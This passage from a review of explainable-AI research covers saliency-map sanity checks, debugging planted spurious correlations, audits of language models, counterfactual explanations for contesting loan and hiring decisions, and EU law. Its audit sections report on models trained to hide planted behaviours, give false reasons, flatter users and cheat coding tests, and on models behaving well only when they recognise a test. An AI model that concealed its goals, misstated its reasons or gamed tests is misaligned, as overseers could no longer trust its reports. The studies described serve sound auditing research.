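Ratings seem to be least reliable as a sign of understanding for the people who most need help. Among people who saw fully faithful heatmaps, the correlations between ratings and accuracy in predicting the AI ranged from .28 to .43. Baer and colleagues then split this group by accuracy. The correlations ranged from .21 to .33 among the 23 people who predicted best, and from −.15 to .10 among the other 28, so a developer could not have used the questionnaire to find the people who were struggling. The groups are small, and splitting people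 by accuracy weakens any correlation with accuracy, so the difference needs confirmation in a larger sample.

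## Explanations for debugging and auditing a model

An explanation is useful for debugging if it helps someone find a real fault and the repaired model performs better on new data. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) similarly describes developers using explanations to find and correct flaws or biases in the algorithm or the training data. Auditors look for the same faults but may leave the repair to the developer.

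Most experiments test whether explanations help people diagnose a model's errors, but not whether they help people fix them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines debugging as diagnosing and fixing errors, but tests only the diagnosis. Recent audits of language models also stop once the auditor has named the fault, so they can't show that the diagnosis led to a better model.

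### A faithful explanation of a faulty model

A debugger needs to find faults that accuracy figures can miss, such as a scan classifier's reliance on a hospital's name, an example from Gilpin and colleagues. Suppose a cancer centre supplied most of the training scans that show cancer, a general hospital supplied most of the others, and each prints its name in the corner of its scans. A network can do well on these scans by reading the name. To use invented figures, it might be right on 95% of new scans from the same two hospitals but only 70% of scans from a third. If the developer has no scans from a third hospital, the accuracy figures won't reveal the problem.

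A faithful heatmap would highlight the name, which would hint at the fault. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour would look more sensible to a doctor but hide the fault. An explanation used for debugging should therefore look wrong when the model is wrong, and a developer who picks the method with the most plausible heatmaps may be picking the one that hides the most faults.

The example also shows why the repair needs to be tested on new data. Suppose the developer covers up the names and retrains the network. Accuracy on scans from the original hospitals might fall from 95% to 88%, because the shortcut no longer works, while accuracy at the third hospital rises from 70% to 86%. Testing only on scans from the original hospitals would make the repair look like a mistake.

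A fault is easier to find if the developer already suspects it. A developer who is worried about hospital names can pick scans with names on them and check whether the heatmap highlights the name. Without that suspicion, the developer has to notice the problem among everything else the heatmaps highlight, and may not be looking at scans that have names on them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that experiments which show people only the cases containing a bug assume that those cases have been selected perfectly. Such experiments may therefore make explanations look more useful than they are.

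### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A debugging tool must at least respond to the model it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back one layer at a time until every layer was random, drawing a new saliency map at each step. If the map still looks the same at the end, it can't have depended on anything the network learned.

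In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. The network could only memorise these labels, so it got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient map scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output. This map changed substantially in both checks, as did GradCAM, which marks broader regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. People may have found such maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good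 reason for the answer "bird".

Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by how far each pixel differs from a blank image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels match the blank image, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit survives even in a random network. The weights do affect whether each score is positive or negative. When the researchers took these signs into account, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero, which anyone judging by eye could easily have missed.

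*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. Researchers still use the weight check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier and found that the classifier's maps changed a lot. But passing doesn't prove much. A method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also pass, because the patterns would change with the weights.

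### Which bugs do heatmaps reveal?

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers and examined the resulting heatmaps. They measured how similar two heatmaps looked on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Bug | How they created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds against the sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background (similarity to the expected map 0.78 to 0.98) |
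| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Looked much as they did with correct labels (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Replaced weights with random numbers, from the top layer down | Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, barely responded |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Sometimes looked normal, although most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

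The heatmaps could clearly expose only the first bug. The network did depend on the backgrounds, since it classified 97% of them correctly with no animal in the picture. The "expected map" in the table was a fairly lenient standard, based on each method's own heatmap for the background alone. Against a stricter standard that put all the weight on the background, most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08.

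The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's answers and one of three types of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three heatmap types were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound; 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds; and 1, 2 and 1 when it had been trained on wrong labels.

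The testers were surest about the wrong labels, even though the heatmaps didn't reveal them. Most said their reason was that the model named the wrong breeds. When the model relied on backgrounds, most noticed that the heatmap wasn't highlighting what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers might have relied more on heatmaps in a task where they couldn't tell whether the model's answers were right.

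### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied faults that the user doesn't know to look for. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's name on an X-ray. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one category. For instance, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

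To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays that it had not classified as pre-puberty. They called the network faulty if it then classified more than 85% of these X-rays as pre-puberty, and normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

When an X-ray had the tag, the faulty networks' heatmaps did highlight it. Their similarity to an ideal map, with all the weight on the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hand X-rays. But normal networks' heatmaps also highlighted the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, although these networks ignored it. A highlighted hospital name is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The developer can paste the name onto other scans and count how many diagnoses change, as the researchers did.

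A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so X-rays without the tag were less informative. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty and normal networks produced very similar maps of these X-rays (a similarity of 0.75). With the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak under the study's guideline, so the fault did affect the maps. But a developer normally has no normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

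The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
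|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. This is slightly too harsh. Even without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people with no explanation rated both the same. Still, they gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, and nobody can work out what to repair from vague doubt. TCAV is also mainly useful for confirming suspicions, because someone has to think of a concept before they can test for it.

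Later work is divided. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the fault is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that explanation methods that did well on its faithfulness tests were also better at exposing a spurious correlation, but the researchers already knew about that correlation. Heatmaps have a much stronger record of confirming visible faults than of discovering unsuspected ones.

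### Was this model trained on toxic comments?

Sparse autoencoder features might do better, because they can represent things other than regions of an image. Guo and colleagues tested them in a small audit. They trained two models on online comments and included toxic comments for only one of them. A judge saw a comment and the one to five features that mattered most to the model, and had to decide whether the model's training data included toxic comments.

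An ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from a fourth or fifth feature. With three, the features alone provided about 96% of the audit's theoretical value. The judge gained much less. Its accuracy improved by 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05). The fourth and fifth features added no new information but still helped the judge, perhaps because they made the same evidence harder to miss.

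Guo and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the judge failed to use information it had, and suggest training as a remedy. But the ideal decider also had an unusual advantage: it knew which features go with which model, whereas the judge could only guess from the labels. With only two models, any consistent difference between them is enough to determine the answer, even if the difference has nothing to do with toxicity.

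The judge was also a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't show how much a human auditor would gain. Because the question named the fault, the task was to confirm a suspicion. A developer with access to the training data could have answered the question by searching for toxic comments.

### Auditors and planted faults

In larger experiments, auditors have to find a fault without being told what it is. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model. People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor.

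The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. Every copy was then trained not to disclose its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

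| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with varied texts supplied | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with varied prompts supplied | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer begun for it, with varied openings supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

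The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and showed the agent the results, without looking inside the model being audited. Interpretability tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

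They did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of the tools that supplied varied openings or texts.

As in the toxic-comment audit, the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The model's features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The prompting tools had a similar problem when the agent had to write the prompts itself, and did no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The comparison therefore depends partly on how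 much work went into making each tool easy to use. Sheshadri and colleagues had also filtered the sparse autoencoder output, but they think further work could improve the results.

Questioning a model works well if it answers truthfully about itself, and an interpretability tool may look useful only because the auditor didn't question the model properly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to follow secret rules and varying whether they explained their answers truthfully. Each model gave yes-or-no answers based on up to four of ten facts. For example, a model might say yes when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. Some models were trained to give their true reasons, some to give false ones, such as the user's lack of authorisation, and some to give only the answer.

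An AI agent saw ten of a model's 100 answers, worked out a rule and used it to predict the other 90. The table shows how often its predictions were right. Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient attribution, and circuit tracing maps how features combine to produce an answer.

| Information added to the ten answers | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
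| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model was honest, the best method was to ask it. When it was misleading, asking it did slightly more harm than good, and the gradient methods helped by about three or four points. The other interpretability tools made little difference either way.

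Zhong and colleagues also found out why. The gradient scores were usually higher for facts that the rule used, while most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input. Given one fact that the rule used and one that it didn't, the gradient methods would rank the used fact higher at least 79% of the time, while sparse autoencoder features would do so about half the time, no better than chance.

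A simple program also did surprisingly well. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them, without looking inside the model or querying it. On the misleading models it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. But its design relied on the rule being a decision tree, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't know.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking for models trained to keep a secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, interpretability tools worked better than reading the model's answers, but writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better still. According to the paper, a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret internally, which leaves nothing for the tools to find.

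Neither *AuditBench* nor *Pando* includes a tool that searches the training data, though this is an obvious alternative for a developer. In the hospital example, a table of diagnoses by hospital would expose the danger before anyone had trained a network. The table wouldn't show whether the network used the hospital's name, but the developer could test that by pasting the name onto other scans. Outside auditors often can't access the training data, so explanations may be more useful to them.

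### What planted faults leave out

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know what an audit should find. If an auditor reports that an ordinary model is secretly biased, there may be no way to tell whether the auditor is right. With a planted fault, a program can grade the report, and researchers can repeat the audit with different tools.

Planting a fault in a model can leave traces that make the fault easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* describes a model trained to hide a particular word. An auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out any that nobody has mentioned. This wouldn't work on a model that misreads an ambiguous instruction, because everything relevant is already in the prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* acknowledges that training had biased some of its models' internal activity towards the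 secret, which made the interpretability tools unrealistically effective.

The traces also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. In *AuditBench*, the tool that had models continue plain text found over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, presumably because plain text resembled those models' training data. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tried four interpretability techniques on models with planted behaviours and found few consistent patterns as to which training methods made the behaviours easier to read. A tool's ranking on one set of models may therefore not carry over to another.

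*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers also check whether a model with a planted fault has kept its general abilities and whether its internal activity still looks natural. Few of the earlier studies it reviews had done so.

The scoring in *AuditBench* also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. This omission matters a great deal in practice because developers have to investigate every reported problem, and the heatmaps that highlighted an irrelevant hospital tag show that false alarms can happen.

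*Would this change your answer?* collects odd behaviour that models show on their own, rather than planting faults. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 was explaining some code and gave the wrong range for a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The names evidently misled it, since it made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

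The researchers gave an AI agent many such cases and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, had helped in audits of planted faults, but none improved the agent's predictions in these cases. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

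The simplest way to find the cause was to edit the prompt and rerun the model, which cost about $1 to $2 per investigation. The experiment barred the agent from doing this because it would have given away the answer. Interpretability tools are most needed where no such check exists, such as finding out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it isn't clear that current methods are good enough for important failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. Poor results on questions with known answers suggest that the tools may also struggle with these harder ones.

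Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas about what might be wrong, which people can then test by other means. *Would this change your answer?* examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a question in English. The tool had pointed to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Four cases are too few to show whether the tools are needed for this, and a guess is useful only if the developer can tell it from the wrong ones. In the Russian case, the developer could have checked the guess by searching the training data for English questions with answers in other languages.

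## Explanations for justifying, changing and contesting a decision

An applicant refused a loan because of a model's output can't repair the model as an engineer might, but they may want to know whether the lender should be using it at all, what would get them a loan next year, or whether the refusal was a mistake. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call these purposes of explanation "justification", "recourse" and "contestability".

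### What separates the three purposes

Justification concerns whether using the model is defensible, considering everyone it might affect. This depends partly on the model's reliability, which developers establish by testing it on cases with known answers. Nobody has to understand how the model works to do this. Justification also depends on whether using the model is morally acceptable. For example, a hospital's model may accurately predict the cost of patients' care and still be an unfair way to decide who gets extra help, because people who need care don't always receive expensive care.

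Recourse is information that helps a person obtain a better decision in future. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got them an interview. Contestability is information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke, review or correct a past decision, or run the procedure again.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
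|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | The model as a whole | A single decision | A single decision |
| Past or future | Every decision the model makes | A future decision | A past decision |
| Relationship | The public relies on experts' assurances | Cooperative: the person accepts the decision | Adversarial: the person suspects an error |
| Burden of proof | Developers and the organisation using the model | None stated | The person affected |

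People who contest a decision bear the burden of proof. They have to find the error, while the organisation holds the model and most of the data. The organisation may also prefer that nobody finds the error, because its discovery could damage the organisation's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, but overturning the decision takes stronger evidence. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review. They also assume that the person is a layperson and that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the model's output, since people can misuse a good prediction or correct a bad one.

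Other authors use these words differently. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw (2025), who holds that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision. One argument for this usage is that an applicant can accept that a model is right 95% of the time and still not know why it refused them. But the reasons for one refusal don't show whether the model treats everyone else fairly, so it makes sense to keep the two kinds of information separate. Alfrink and colleagues, in a 2023 framework, use "contestability" much more broadly, to mean protection against illegitimate and unjust decision-making in general, which includes much of what the table calls justification.

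### Advice that an applicant can act on

Researchers usually provide recourse through counterfactual explanations. A program searches for the smallest change to an application that would make the model accept it. Some results are useless as advice, such as telling a rejected job applicant that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger. Designers therefore restrict the search to things people can change, and prefer results that change only a few of them. Offering several options also helps, because one person may find it easier to earn more and another to take a course.

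Even a counterfactual about something changeable can be bad advice. In a 2021 paper that Huang and Grote discuss, Karimi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual shows what would have to be different but not how to make it different. It also treats each input as independent, although changing one often changes others.

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of annual income and two points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with 50 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the same job for four years has 48 points. The lender's letter gives a counterfactual explanation, "Had you earned $42,000, we would have approved the loan." The applicant finds a new job that pays $42,000 and applies again, but their years in the job have gone back to zero, so they now have only 42 points. They would have needed $50,000 from a new employer,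 though a $2,000 raise from the old one would have been enough. Links between inputs can also help the applicant. If the lender counts savings, a higher income may raise those too, and the applicant may need a smaller raise than the letter says.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest counterfactual. Their method works out the side effects of each action using a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each input depends on the others. In the example, it would treat "ask for a raise" and "change jobs" as separate actions with different results. But somebody has to supply the equations, and a lender may know little about how applicants' incomes, savings and jobs affect one another.

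Following the advice should ideally make someone a better borrower as well as raise their score. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it is supposed to track, so that the lender approves the loan and the applicant repays it. Paying off a debt probably makes an applicant a safer borrower, but closing an unused account because the model happens to penalise it may not.

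Recourse also assumes that the refusal was correct. If it was based on a mistake, the advice can harm the applicant, who may spend a year earning more money to qualify for a loan they should already have been given.

### A different counterfactual for contesting

Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the model used a factor it shouldn't have, often a trait such as race, sex or age. People can't easily change these traits, so a program that searches for recourse advice leaves them out. This makes the resulting counterfactual useful as advice, but it tends to remove the evidence that a complaint would need.

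Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had had one more year of experience. A computer ranks this as the smallest change that reverses the decision. The company would also have hired him if he had been white. Knowing about the year of experience helps him plan, while knowing about the effect of race gives him grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the effect of race even though it isn't ranked as the smallest change, because it is doubtful that anyone can sensibly measure whether a different race is a larger change than another year of work.

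Checking one trait at a time isn't enough, because a decision may depend on a combination of traits. A model that rejects an applicant might still reject them if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. With three yes-or-no traits, there are seven combinations to check: three that change one trait, three that change two, and one that changes all three. In general, *n* such traits give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten traits give 1,023.

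Huang and Grote consider this growth a serious drawback, but the computing is often easy. A lender can run a simple credit model a thousand times in moments and list only the combinations that reverse the decision. Agreeing on which traits to include is harder, as is making sure that a lender with something to hide runs the check honestly.

The check can also miss indirect discrimination. In a segregated city, a model that isn't given applicants' race may penalise them for a postcode that largely reveals it. Nobody can therefore change race and rerun the model. The applicant would have to ask what the model would have decided with a different postcode, and then show that the postcode was a proxy for race.

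Statistics about groups don't settle an individual complaint, since a model may approve the same share of people in two groups and still reject one person because of their race. One such rejection also doesn't prove that the model puts the whole group at a disadvantage.

### Behm, Yaojun and Aisha

Huang and Grote use three cases to test how far counterfactuals help people contest decisions. The first is a real case in which Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose hiring algorithm used the results of a personality test. This led to a lawsuit on the grounds that the test was irrelevant to the work and caused the algorithm to reject people with certain mental health conditions.

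Behm needed the counterfactual "Had you not scored badly on the personality test, you would have got an interview." If this was false, he could hardly claim that the test cost him the job. If it was true, he had grounds for a review, but only with other evidence that his illness caused the low score and that it didn't matter for the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second claim. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports, so a lender or employer can't tell from the model alone which explanations will help which people. By contrast, "Had you been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough by itself.

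In the second case, which is invented, a hospital uses a model to predict people's risk of chronic fatigue from their lifestyle and basic health history. The model places Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk, and the explanation is that he would not have been at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has some evidence that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

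This gives Yaojun grounds for a review, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Thalassaemia causes anaemia and often fatigue, so he may well be at high risk for a reason the model missed. A doctor reviewing the case might keep the prediction and change the treatment, since advice to take iron could harm him. The counterfactual helps only if Yaojun, or someone advising him, knows enough about iron and thalassaemia to see the problem.

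Aisha, who is also invented, applies for a mortgage. The bank requires monthly debt payments below 40% of income. She pays $1,500 out of $5,000, which is 30%, but the bank's system refuses her because a typing error, a faulty formula or outdated data has put her ratio above the limit. If the bank tells her, "Had your ratio been below 40%, we would have approved the mortgage," she can see that something is wrong. She would learn nothing about the mistake if it told her instead that a larger deposit would have helped.

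A counterfactual can therefore give Aisha grounds for a review, but only if she happens to receive the right one. It would be much simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The bank could then fix any error and run the application again. Her case is also an exception to the rule that recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals, because the statement about the 40% ratio exposes the mistake in her record and would also be ordinary advice for someone whose debts really were too high.

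### When is there enough evidence to reverse a decision?

All three people might get a review, but it may not end in their favour. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker, under their own policy, to reverse a decision.

Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. A refusal is wrong if, given the true facts about the applicant, a person like them really has at least that chance. The lender has only a model's estimate of the chance, calculated from a record that may contain mistakes. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate is inaccurate or because the record is wrong.

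Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods can reveal errors near an applicant's case without showing that the decision about the applicant is wrong. For example, a counterfactual might show that a lender who refused someone with a debt of $14,000 would have approved the same person with a debt of $13,900. Most people would expect such similar applicants to get the same answer. If they are right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The expectation can also be mistaken, since a lender may properly refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone almost identical aged 18.

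LIME provides even weaker evidence. Its scores might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's estimated chance of repayment, which seems backwards. This suggests that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are inaccurate. But if the applicant's real chance is 30% and the estimate is 35%, the refusal is still correct. Most models make some errors, so an error for similar applications is very little evidence that this decision was wrong.

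These results are compatible with the more favourable view of counterfactuals in Behm's case. A nearby error may be enough to trigger a review even if it can't justify a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections to concentrate on factual errors. A lender that would have approved someone if not for their race has wronged them, even if it accurately estimated their chance of repaying.

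They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is a mistake in the record, like the one in Aisha's. If the model would have approved her with the correct figure, the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce early drafts or the document's version history. A perfect decision-maker with this information would make no more mistakes on average than one without it. But the model usually has no input for such a fact, so the student has to persuade a person.

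The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting random numbers, so a lender could train many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different answers for a particular applicant. Suppose it trains 100, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Only one answer is correct given the facts on file, so either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of getting this applicant wrong. In general, this minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

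This is a good reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 40% is the chance of error when someone is about to pick a model at random, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If anything, the refusal is slightly supported by the 60 of the 100 models that also refused. Their agreement doesn't prove it right, though, because all 100 models learned from the same data and may have learned the same mistake.

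### Who chooses the explanation

An organisation that can choose between several true counterfactuals can send the one that suits it best. Suppose an applicant would have got a loan with either fewer missed payments or a different postcode. A lender worried about a discrimination claim has a reason to mention only the payments. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this "explanation hacking". The explanation is true, so checking that it is faithful to the model would not expose the problem.

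Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is to require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think this is too limited for contesting a decision. Even if missed payments were the main reason for refusing an application, the applicant would still have a complaint if changing only their race would have reversed the decision.

They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test score, and then with a different race. He could have ruled out some suspicions and confirmed others, instead of being told something true but useless, such as that a PhD would have got him the job. People also know things about themselves that the organisation doesn't, which can help them choose what to ask.

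But they may not know which of these things matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about their own life than the doctor does but needs the doctor's questions to work out what is relevant. A case worker could help someone contesting a decision in the same way. Huang and Grote adopt the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge should help people choose their questions and interpret the answers. A model card, a short document describing a model and its performance, could also be expanded to list the inputs that matter most on average.

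The number of questions has to be limited to protect privacy, because an outsider with enough answers may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. But a limit of five questions wouldn't even cover the seven combinations of three yes-or-no traits. People would have to decide whether to start with their strongest suspicion or spread their questions over different subjects, and they might still miss the evidence they need. Huang and Grote want the balance between privacy and access to depend on how much is at stake.

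Case workers cost money, and the information they obtain may expose business secrets. It can also help people game the model, which is easier for those who already have money and good advice. Another objection is that organisations would have to explain automated decisions more fully than they explain human ones. Huang and Grote present their proposal as one possible arrangement and leave open how much cost is reasonable. They argue more firmly that counterfactuals shouldn't be treated as a cheap solution that works without support.

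Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs, mainly to find out whether a mistake in their record changed the result. Both proposals leave the organisation in control of the model. An applicant who suspects the lender of hiding something would have to trust it to run their questions on the same model it used to refuse them. An independent body could run the questions instead, but this would cost more.

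### What the law requires

European law already entitles people to some of this information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in 2023, ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

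Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

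BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, quotes the central requirement that the company describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result. The company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the dispute can be handled in closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

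The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a letter containing one well-chosen counterfactual might comply. But if the company chose that counterfactual to hide a different one, the letter would hardly serve the Court's stated purpose of enabling the person to challenge the decision.

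Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to more than this. They think this right covers the data used, limited what-if questions, a chance to submit new evidence, and figures on how far equally good models disagree. The case for showing people their data is strong, because the regulation gives them access to it and expects organisations to correct inaccuracies. The right to express a point of view also supports letting them submit new evidence. The case for figures on disagreement is weaker, because it relies on a general duty to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors, and the figures describe models the organisation never used to make the decision.

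Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision, so it can cover cases that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. BEUC notes that Article 86 doesn't apply if the GDPR already provides the explanation.

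This right, set out in Article 86, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this general starting date remains in place for provisions without dates of their own. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment doesn't postpone.

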